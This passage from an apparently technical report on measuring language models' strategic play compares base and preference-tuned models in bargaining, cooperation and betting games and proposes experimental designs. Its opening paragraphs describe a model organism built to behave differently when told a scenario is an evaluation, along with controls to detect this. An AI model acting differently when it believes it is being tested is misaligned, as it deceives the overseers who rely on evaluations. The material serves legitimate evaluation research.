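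A tester can run the same game with and without a statement that it is a test, to see whether the model plays differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies this method to a model built for studying evaluation awareness. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made a marker behaviour more frequent, and telling it that the scenario wasn't one almost eliminated the behaviour. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

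Because the researchers built this model for the purpose, its response doesn't show how strongly ordinary models would react. The added line also changes the prompt's wording, which can alter play by itself. The tester should include a third version of the prompt with an unrelated sentence of similar length. If the score changes only when the prompt mentions a test, awareness of being tested is a more likely explanation.

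## Comparing base models with preference-tuned models

Most of the models in the preceding tests are preference-tuned. To find out whether preference tuning makes models better or worse at strategy, testers can give the same task to a base model and its tuned version.

### Prediction, play and advice

A comparison of base and preference-tuned models can test three abilities. In the van game, a model could predict what buyers will offer, set the seller's price itself, or advise a person who sets it.

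Better prediction improves play only when it changes the choice. Suppose that 30% of buyers offer €9,000, and that a seller earns an average of €1,300 a van by asking €7,000 but €900 by asking €9,000. A model that estimates the share of high offers at 60% will ask €9,000 and earn €400 less per van. A model that estimates it at 45% is also wrong, but it still asks €7,000, so the error doesn't reduce its earnings.

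A model can also predict well and play badly, as GPT-4 did when it predicted an opponent's alternating moves but didn't act on the prediction. If a model just does what it expects a person to do, it will repeat people's mistakes. Cicero's record shows that a strong player can be a weak adviser. Evidence about a model's skill at prediction, play or advice therefore doesn't settle how good it is at the other two. The largest comparison of base and tuned models tested prediction, a few smaller ones tested play, and none of those discussed here tested advice.

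### Predicting people's choices in 120 pairs of models

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. The pairs came from 23 model families, and each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. Most of the decisions came from the GLEE benchmark's bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation games. The other 3,900 came from Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes games that 195 people played against GPT-4's strategies.

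For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, followed by the start of an answer. They read the probability the model gave each choice as the next token. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, for example, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The model's score for a family of games was the correlation between these predictions and what people did, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting.

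Two filters removed unreliable comparisons. Both models in a pair had to put at least 80% of their probability, on average, on the available choices. At least one of them also had to reach a correlation of 0.3, because comparing two models that both predict badly is not very informative. Of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four families of games), 235 passed.

| Which model predicted better | Base | Tuned |
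|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 75 | 4 |
| **Persuasion** | 32 | 4 |
| **Price negotiation** | 25 | 1 |
| **Repeated matrix games** | 81 | 13 |
| **Total** | 213 | 22 |

Without any filters, the base model still won 380 of the 480 comparisons (79%). The filters raise its share to 91%, which makes the result look more one-sided.

Shapira and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the overall result. This overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and they aren't. All the models predicted the same decisions, Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons, and some tuned models appear in two pairs. The base models' advantage is still convincing, since they won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

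A base model can predict people's decisions better than its tuned version without predicting them well. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, compared with −0.03 for the tuned version. Even 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and no model reached 0.5 in the bargaining games. Correlation also ignores errors that affect every prediction equally. If a model's probabilities were all 0.2 too high, its correlation would be the same as if they were accurate, but a seller who relied on them might choose the wrong price.

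Format may explain part of the gap between base and tuned models, but base models still won more often when both saw the same format. In the main comparison, base models saw plain text, tuned models saw the chat format that their developers had trained them on, and base models won 9.7 times as often. The ratio was five when both saw plain text and 5.3 when both saw the chat format, which was new to the base models. Different pairs may have passed the filters in each comparison, however, so the lower ratios may not be due to format.

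A tuned model might also give its own choice instead of predicting someone else's. To check this, the researchers tried prompts that asked what a participant had decided, or that described the participant as, for example, selfish or emotional. Ten versions produced enough usable data from the bargaining and price negotiation games, and in these, base models outperformed tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The other four versions failed, mostly because base models no longer put their probability on the available choices once the structured answer format was removed.

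### Where tuned models predict better

Tuned models did better than base models when there were no earlier rounds. The researchers tested 71 pairs of base and tuned models on 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once, and 90 pairs on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). They also separated the first round of the longer games from later rounds.

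| Which model predicted better | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Matrix games played once** | 14 | 57 |
| **Lotteries** | 28 | 62 |
| **Bargaining, first round** | 32 | 61 |
| **Bargaining, later rounds** | 82 | 4 |
| **Price negotiation, first round** | 33 | 39 |
| **Price negotiation, later rounds** | 56 | 1 |
| **Persuasion, first round** | 23 | 30 |
| **Persuasion, later rounds** | 31 | 8 |

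The tuned models' lead in the first round is clear only in bargaining. Their other first-round leads, 39 wins to 33 and 30 to 23, could easily be due to chance. But the tuned models' lead in matrix games played once held for all 12 types of game, and the base models' lead in later rounds is large in every game.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts models' predictions away from what people do and towards what people approve of or what a textbook recommends. In games played once, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'. Favouring the textbook answer therefore helped tuned models predict people's choices in these games. Over many rounds, people bluff, bear grudges and return favours, and the same tendency makes the predictions less accurate.

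This explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that tuning damages a model, because a damaged model should predict worse everywhere. From the second round, however, the prompt contains the person's earlier choices, so the base model's advantage may instead come from being better at continuing a pattern it has just read. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or something else. Shuffling the history, or replacing it with another player's, would help to separate these explanations.

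The study has other limits. All of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, because developers of closed models rarely release the base version. The decisions had only two or three options, so the study doesn't show how well either kind of model would predict the size of a counteroffer. The people were playing against models, although GLEE's participants weren't told this.

The paper calls the tuned models "aligned", a term that covers any training after the base stage, usually instruction tuning on example answers followed by preference tuning. At least one of these models, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, had only instruction tuning. The results therefore show the combined effect of this training and can't be attributed to raters' preferences alone. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader and more accurate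 term "post-training".

### How preference tuning can remove a strategy

Shapira and colleagues' proposed mechanism does concern preferences. In the standard method, training raises the average reward, r, that a model's answers get from the reward model. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, and the number β sets the size of that penalty. The policy (the set of probabilities for each answer) that strikes the best balance is

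π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before tuning and π*(x) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that an opponent has just defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Before tuning, the model cooperates 60% of the time and retaliates 40% of the time. Raters prefer the cooperative reply, which gets a reward 1 higher, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the weight on cooperating by exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39 relative to the weight on retaliating, so the new probability of retaliating is

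0.4 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. A weaker penalty allows a larger change. With β at 0.25, the model would retaliate about 1% of the time, and with β at 1, about 20%. A strategy that was already rare nearly disappears: one that started at 5% would fall to 0.7% with β at 0.5. The raters never said that the model shouldn't retaliate. They only liked the other reply somewhat better.

Whether this lowers the model's score depends on why the opponent defected. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. The table shows the model's points over the next two rounds if it retaliates once and then cooperates, and if it cooperates in both.

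| | Retaliates once | Cooperates twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent always defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Opponent plays Tit for Tat and defected by accident** | 5 | 6 |

Tuning lowers the model's expected score from 0.40 to 0.08 against the opponent who always defects, and raises it from 5.60 to 5.92 against the opponent who defected by mistake. Because the loss and the gain are equal, tuning raises the average score if more than half of the defections in the opponent pool are accidents. Tuning does more harm if opponents learn from the model's reaction, because they defect more against a model that rarely retaliates.

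A better player would tell the two opponents apart, and a preference-tuned model could still learn to do this. The reward can depend on the whole conversation, so raters who notice that an opponent has defected ten times in a row may prefer a reply that retaliates. Tuning is most likely to interfere when raters judge the tone of a single message.

Shapira and colleagues took the formula from earlier theoretical work and didn't measure rewards or β for any of their models. The formula describes the ideal end point of one kind of training, which real training may not reach. It also doesn't cover instruction tuning, so any change that appears before the preference stage needs another explanation.

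### Playing unpredictably

Some games directly penalize players for relying on a narrow set of moves. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play Rock-Paper-Scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move and always countered the most likely one. They also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that searched the most likely hiding place.

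One tuned version was from Meta. The others came from Tülu 3, a training recipe that applies instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI releases each stage separately. The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds. A player who chose at random would score 0 in Rock-Paper-Scissors and about 71 in hide-and-seek.

| | Base | Tülu, instruction-tuned | Tülu, preference-tuned | Tülu, all stages | Meta's tuned version |
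|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock-Paper-Scissors, 8B** | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| **Rock-Paper-Scissors, 70B** | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| **Hide-and-seek, 8B** | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| **Hide-and-seek, 70B** | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base model performed best every time. In hide-and-seek, instruction tuning lowered the scores of the two model sizes by about 52 and 45 points, and preference tuning lowered them by another 32 and 36. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, preference tuning caused the larger drop. Raters' preferences can't explain the whole loss, since much of it occurred during instruction tuning.

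The scores are payoffs, so the study measures play rather than prediction. But because of the program's advance knowledge, the score comes close to measuring how exploitable a model is, and random play scores well whatever its cause. A model that hadn't understood the rules and picked at random would have beaten all ten. The base model may have spread its probability over several moves because it was unsure how the text would continue, which happens to be good play here. Against an opponent who plays rock 80% of the time, which West and Potts didn't test, the same habit would miss most of the available points.

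Part of the tuned models' weakness may also be easy to repair. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines matching pennies, a game like the Heads-or-Tails example, in which players must choose suitable probabilities and then act on them unpredictably. The language models tested played nearly the same move every time. With a tool that generated random choices, every model could follow probabilities that the researchers prescribed. When the models had to choose the probabilities themselves, some stopped using the tool as their own prize for one outcome rose. This was a strategic mistake that a randomiser can't fix, because a player's equilibrium probabilities in this game depend on the other player's prizes. Tests that compare base and tuned models should therefore score a model's choice of probabilities separately from its ability to follow them.

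### Cooperation at each stage of training

Researchers have often suspected that preference tuning makes models more cooperative, because raters like cooperative answers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coopshift* with seven model families, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that each have a published base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model from one further training stage. That further stage is preference tuning in most of the families, but a form of reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath.

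Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. In six of the games, players chose between two actions, one of which the researchers counted as cooperative. With 40 rounds visible, models from the two later training stages cooperated less on average than the base models in all six.

The base models have a problem that the average doesn't show. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. The table shows how often each family's models contributed, averaged over four payoff settings.

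| Share of decisions to contribute | Base | Instruction-tuned | Further stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2** | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| **Tülu 3** | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| **Zephyr** | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| **InternLM2** | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| **Nemotron-Cascade** | 15% | 53% | 41% |
| **OLMo 3** | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three base models contributed almost every time, whatever the payoffs were, which looks more like a habit of completing the prompt in one way than a strategy. Without those three families, the average contribution rises from 27% for base models to 38% after instruction tuning and 47% after the further stage, which reverses the conclusion about this game. The conclusion does not reverse in a game about restraint in using a shared resource, where base models from OLMo 3, InternLM2 and Zephyr also held back more than their tuned versions.

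Models from later training stages earned fewer points on average than the base models in the public goods game and in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But every player was a copy of the same model, so these averages measure how well a model's copies do together, not how well it would do with other players. In one three-player version of the public goods game, each player earns 1.8 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone contributor earns 0.6 while the other two get 1.6 each. A base model that always contributes would therefore earn 1.8 with its copies but 0.6 with two players who never contribute.

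Liu and colleagues' main finding is that a longer history reduced cooperation more in tuned models than in base models. Showing the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points for instruction-tuned models and 11 points after preference tuning, so most of the change appeared before preference tuning. These estimates are rough because the study covered only seven model families. The extra fall at the instruction stage is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 13.7, and the further 2.8 points could be chance. A base model that always contributes also doesn't respond to the history, which makes the base models look steadier than a competent player would be.

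On other measures, tuned models appear more strategic. Their cooperation fell more, on average, when cooperating meant giving up more of their own payoff. In the shared-resource game, the researchers gave all the models the same past records and told them either that this was the last round or that another was 99% likely. Being told that another round was likely raised restraint by 6 points for base models, 14 for instruction-tuned models and 25 for models that had gone through the further stage of tuning. A player who thinks ahead should show more restraint when another round is likely, but the same instruction had almost no effect on average in the public goods game.

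Tuned models' cooperation can also depend on how the actions are labeled. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three large instruction-tuned models cooperated in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma when asked only to name an action, but not when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". Comparisons of base and tuned versions that use the usual labels may therefore be measuring how each reacts to the words.

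Tuned models also differ from one another in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso attributes these differences to how developers train their models, but without the base versions for comparison, the effect of tuning can't be separated from differences between the base models. The results do show that knowing a model is preference-tuned isn't enough to predict how it will play.

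### GPT-4-Base in a wargame

The best-known comparison in a crisis simulation comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), though it is now mostly of historical interest. The study tested five models in the eight-nation wargame that Elbaum and Panter later used. One was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without instruction or safety tuning. The table shows results from the scenario that began without a conflict.

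| | GPT-4-Base | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent, non-nuclear actions** | 5.7% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| **Nuclear actions** | 7.1% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| **Average escalation score** | 19.1 | 9.8 | 20.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more readily than any tuned model. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Yet GPT-3.5, which was tuned, had a slightly higher escalation score. The score adds up a nation's actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many as GPT-4-Base. Tuning therefore appears to make an enormous difference when measured by nuclear actions alone, but no consistent difference when measured by escalation scores alone.

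The comparison has several limitations. GPT-4-Base had a shorter context window, so the researchers left out the record of past actions and gave it only summaries of their consequences, though they report that similar changes to the prompt made no significant difference. Each model played each scenario only ten times. The same model also controlled all eight nations, so one reckless strike could provoke others, and the percentages reflect both a model's tendencies and its responses to copies of itself.

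Base models continue text, so GPT-4-Base may also have been continuing a story plausibly rather than trying to achieve anything for its nation. Stories about rival nations with nuclear weapons often end in war. Rivera and colleagues expected GPT-4-Base to give less precise answers and reported its results separately for that reason.

Most importantly, the experiment measured escalation, not success. The nations had goals, but no rule determined whether they reached them. Under a rule like Payne's, which gave territory to whichever side used more force, GPT-4-Base might well have beaten GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of tuning used in 2023 made extreme actions rarer, but it can't show whether tuning made the models better or worse strategists.

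### A test with four arms

A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and separate the kinds of training that these studies combine.

| Arm | Training | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| **Base** | Predicting text | Starting point |
| **Instruction-tuned** | Base, plus example instructions and answers | Against base: learning to follow instructions |
| **Rater-tuned** | Instruction-tuned, plus raters' preferences | Against instruction-tuned: raters' preferences |
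| **Payoff-tuned** | Instruction-tuned, plus payoffs from games | Against rater-tuned: what the training rewards |

The rater-tuned and payoff-tuned arms should differ only in how the better reply is chosen. The tester could collect pairs of replies to the same game positions and use them for both arms. Raters would choose between the replies without seeing any results. For the payoff-tuned arm, the tester would play out each position many times with each reply and prefer the one that earned more on average. The amount of training and the penalty β should be the same in both arms.

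The choice of training method could still favour one arm of the comparison. Direct preference optimisation worked very badly with game rewards in Xu and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a second method before concluding that a model learns little from payoffs.

Anyone with the hardware can already run the first three arms of this design on published models, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 each include a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned model. Their developers collected preferences over general answers rather than moves in games, which makes the result less precise but more representative of the models people use. The tester should use the version from the end of the preference stage, because Tülu 3's final version has also gone through reinforcement learning.

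All four arms then need the same tasks, with a separate score for each ability:

- For prediction, the models estimate what people did in games that none of them saw in training. The tester reports whether the probabilities were too high or too low as well as the correlation.
- For play, each model faces the same opponent pool, which includes both players who exploit weakness and players who sometimes defect by accident. The tester reports the model's own payoff and the joint payoff, with neutral labels for the actions and with and without a randomising tool.
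- For advice, people play with a model's suggestions at hand, and the score is what those people earn.

Advice is the hardest to compare fairly. A base model asked for help may reply with more questions or continue the asker's story. Showing every model the same few examples of a question and a useful answer would reduce this problem. For prediction and play, the tester can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of the listed actions, as Shapira and colleagues did, and reporting how much probability each model assigned to anything else. Base models that always give the same answer, as three did in the public goods game, need a separate line in the results.

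The rater-tuned arm can also be used to test the formula directly. If the tester trains with a reward model, both β and the difference in reward between retaliating and cooperating are known, so the formula predicts how often the tuned model should retaliate in each position. If the model retaliates much less often than predicted, something other than the raters' preferences is narrowing its play.

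Testing one base model wouldn't be enough, because model families differ so much. In Liu and colleagues' data, the effect of instruction tuning on the response to history had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across families. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points, a tester would need about 17 families ((2.8 × 7.3 / 5)²). Few developers publish models from every training stage, and someone would have to train the payoff arm for each family.

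The pattern of scores would show developers what to change. If the rater-tuned models score lower than the instruction-tuned ones and the payoff-tuned models score higher, the problem is what raters reward, and showing raters the outcomes might help. If both score lower than the instruction-tuned models, both kinds of further tuning are narrowing play, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the earlier model would be the natural remedy. If the instruction-tuned models already show the loss, developers should look first at the example answers.

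## Testing whether results hold in new games and tasks

Passing these checks shows only that a model plays the tested games well. People often want to claim that a ranking also carries over to other tasks, so that if model A beats model B at selling vans, A will also beat B at negotiating leases. Or they want to claim that the effects of training carry over, so that training B to sell vans will also make it better at negotiating leases. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, B might overtake A at selling vans by learning what the simulated buyers accept, but still lose to A at everything else.

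### A tournament of generated games

Testing a ranking in new games requires games that no model has seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates them. All are two-player, zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. Kuhn poker belongs to this family, but most of the games are stranger. In one, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A pair of Jacks adds 3 to a hand's value, and every King subtracts 3.

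The program rejects games that take too long or that favour one seat too heavily under random play. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 drafts, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in spring 2026, and three newer ones played in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models played every deal from both seats. They received the rulebook and the legal actions but had no memory of earlier deals. The harness replaced unusable replies with random moves, which made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

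For each match between models i and j, a regression estimates

y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε

where y is the chips that i gains minus the chips that j gains, α is a model's strength and ε is luck. If i wins 3 chips, j loses 3 and y is 6. The strengths add up to zero, so an average model scores 0. Because the formula accounts for the opponent's strength, a model gets less credit for beating a weak opponent.

| | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
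|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| **GPT-5.4** | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
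| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| **Qwen 3.5** | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

GPT-6 Astra's expected margin over Llama is 0.72 − (−2.56) = 3.28, so it wins about 1.6 chips a game. Its expected margin over GPT-5.4 is only 0.08, so the order of the top four is unsettled. Ranking the models by wins instead of chips also changes the order somewhat (the two rankings correlate at 0.77). Chips are the fairer measure here because the prompt told the models to maximise them.

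Even the top model did badly in some games. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra scored almost one chip per game below average. It had correctly worked out an equilibrium that includes bluffing, but Llama called every bet, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed.

The top six models led the weakest three by more when the best move depended heavily on how the rest of the deal would unfold. Their lead was 1.89 chips a game larger in the third of games where this mattered most than in the third where it mattered least. The lead was smaller in games where the best move depended heavily on who the opponent was. The ranking may therefore reflect skill at planning ahead more than at reading an opponent, although a single deal gives a model little chance to learn about its opponent.

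All four model families tested won more chips with a larger reasoning budget, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that result depended on three games. Model judges also rated samples of the models' written reasoning. Reasoning about a model's own cards was associated with higher winnings in games where those cards mattered most, as was planning ahead in games that depend on later play. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such link.

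### Play against an equilibrium

The tournament compares models only with each other, so all of them could be playing badly. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play both seats against them. Five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

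Breaking even with an equilibrium player is limited evidence of skill, because a model could do so and still be easy for others to exploit. In the earlier Heads-or-Tails game, a row player who always plays Heads earns 0.2 a round against the column player's equilibrium strategy, the same as equilibrium play would earn. But that player loses 1 a round to an opponent who always plays Tails.

Shadarevian and colleagues therefore gave each model the same prompt ten times at positions where the equilibrium strategy randomises. No model randomised as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these positions. But predictable play loses far less in these games than in Rock-Paper-Scissors. If a model played the equilibrium everywhere else, an opponent who knew its habits at these positions would gain only about 0.02 chips a deal from Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average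 and 0.13 from the weakest.

They also calculated the regret of 66,306 decisions in 24 of the solved games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of each deal. On the easiest third of the games, frontier models chose a move with no regret 98% of the time, compared with 89% for the weakest models. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra's overall figure was 99.1%. However, only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score, so the models' moves haven't been compared with perfect play in most of the games that best distinguish the models.

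### Opponents and games outside the tournament

The ranking also held against opponents that weren't language models. Three of the models wrote complete strategies for 20 games, which the engine ran as fixed programs. Among three models that played without seeing the programs, each extra chip of tournament strength was associated with 0.92 extra chips of margin against them (95% interval 0.24 to 1.58). Showing the models the program raised their margin by 0.72 chips a game. In five solved games, GPT-5.4 scored 81% on a scale from the worst response (0%) to the best (100%) when the program was hidden, and played about as well as a best response when it could read the program.

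Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the generator and predicted each model's strength in them before play began. Ten models then played 440 matches. The rank correlation between predicted and observed strength was 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99). Compared with the 50-game ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to third, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each dropped one place, and the other seven kept their places.

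These games came from the same generator, so the models may have benefited from the same familiarity with betting. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95).

Shadarevian and colleagues then built six games outside both generators and fixed their analysis before play:

| | What players do | Correlation with the 50-game ranking |
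|---|---|---|
| **Hidden Agenda** | Pursue secret objectives, then make accusations | 0.88 |
| **Market Salad** | Draft cards while avoiding a harmful rank | 0.66 |
| **Declare Race** | Choose when to end the game with a claim that may be a bluff | 0.84 |
| **Board game** | Fight on a partly hidden map with secret goals | 0.79 |
| **Market** | Compete over products for an unknown number of rounds | 0.78 |
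| **Negotiation** | Agree a contract on four issues with private values | 0.82 |
| **All six together** | | 0.95 |

The market and the negotiation are the most useful additions because neither is zero-sum. In the negotiation, models that ranked higher in the original ranking earned more for themselves. The ranking's correlation with the joint value they created was only 0.54, which could be due to chance in a sample of ten models. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

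### Payoffs and ratings as predictors

The ranking could hold across games simply because some models are better at everything. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the ranking with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard based on people's votes. LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the 50-game ranking across eleven models, and 0.72 with results in the six new games across the ten models ranked in the table.

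| | 50 betting games | Six new games | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Qwen 3.5** | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

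A partial correlation estimates how closely two rankings would agree if a third were held fixed. For these ten models, the betting games have a correlation of 0.95 with the new games, and LMArena has a correlation of 0.72 with each. With LMArena held fixed, the correlation between the betting games and the new games is

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models. Shadarevian and colleagues made this calculation after their planned test, which gave 0.98 (0.76 to 1.00) on the three new games that all ten models had finished by then.

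If we instead use the same formula to hold scores in the betting games fixed, LMArena's correlation with the new games falls from 0.72 to less than 0.2. So once we know how models score in the betting games, their LMArena scores add little information about how they do in the new games.

LMArena's ratings, which are based on people's votes, help predict how well models play, mostly because they separate strong models from weak ones. Among the five strongest models, the ratings have a correlation of −0.6 with results in the new games, compared with 0.7 for results in the betting games. Five models are too few for either figure to mean much, but a buyer choosing between two leading models would have good reason to rely on betting-game payoffs rather than LMArena's ratings.

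This comparison is weaker evidence about whether people can rate strategic advice, because LMArena's voters judge ordinary chatbot answers. It also favors the betting games, which share an engine, a style of rulebook and a set of opponents with the new games. A model that reads long rulebooks well would do well in both. LMArena's votes may not capture that ability, but a mathematics or coding benchmark might. Shadarevian and colleagues didn't test whether such a benchmark would predict results in the new games as well as the betting games do.

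Their results also cover only two-player games, and the models never faced the same opponent with any memory of an earlier deal. A negotiator who deals with the same supplier every month needs to learn from past behaviour and protect a reputation. The tournament is good evidence that the ranking transfers to other short games, but it doesn't show whether the ranking holds in long relationships or alliances.

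### When one game doesn't predict another

*LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It concludes that success in one strategic game doesn't guarantee success in others. The researchers tested 15 models, most from 2023, in five games. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Trust Game and a Dictator Game, each both once and repeatedly. They also played Nim, a mathematical game about removing stones, and Who Is Spy, in which players describe a secret word and try to identify the one player whose word is different.

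GPT-4 had the highest rating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the repeated Trust Game and Nim. But it came twelfth of 14 models in the Trust Game played once, and last of the six that could play Who Is Spy. Phoenix, a small open model, came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma played once and last in the repeated version. Across the 14 models, rankings in the single and repeated versions correlate at about −0.2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and −0.1 for the Trust Game.

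Chen and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the ratings. Under the update rule they describe, chance alone would keep a rating fluctuating by around 50 points in either direction. That fluctuation could explain many of the smaller differences, but not GPT-4's drop from 1,248 in the repeated Trust Game to 872 when the game is played once.

A better explanation is that some of these games measure what a model is inclined to do more than how well it plays. The Trust Game has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, since cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Yet in one-round games, GPT-4 usually cooperated in the Trust Game and betrayed the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Dictator Game isn't strategic, because the other player has no choice and a model scores higher simply by keeping more. The models in GENSTRAT were told to maximise their chips, so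 differences in their aims probably mattered less.

The GENSTRAT results also support part of Chen and colleagues' conclusion. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the new board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. No single new game produced a ranking as close to the original as all six did together. It is risky to choose a model for one game because it scored high in another, and much safer to rely on an average over many varied games, as long as the new task resembles them.

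### Training a model on games

If strategic skill is general, training a model on a few games should help it in other games and tasks. The usual method is self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and reinforcement learning makes the winner's replies more likely. The opponent improves along with the model, so the games stay difficult.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading negotiation. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The training then subtracts the average result for that game and seat:

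A = R − b

Here R is the result, b is the running average and A determines how strongly the training reinforces the replies. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win for that player counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3, so the model gets less credit for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

The main results are average scores on eight tests, six on mathematics and two on graduate-level science and general knowledge. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

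| Average score on eight tests | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
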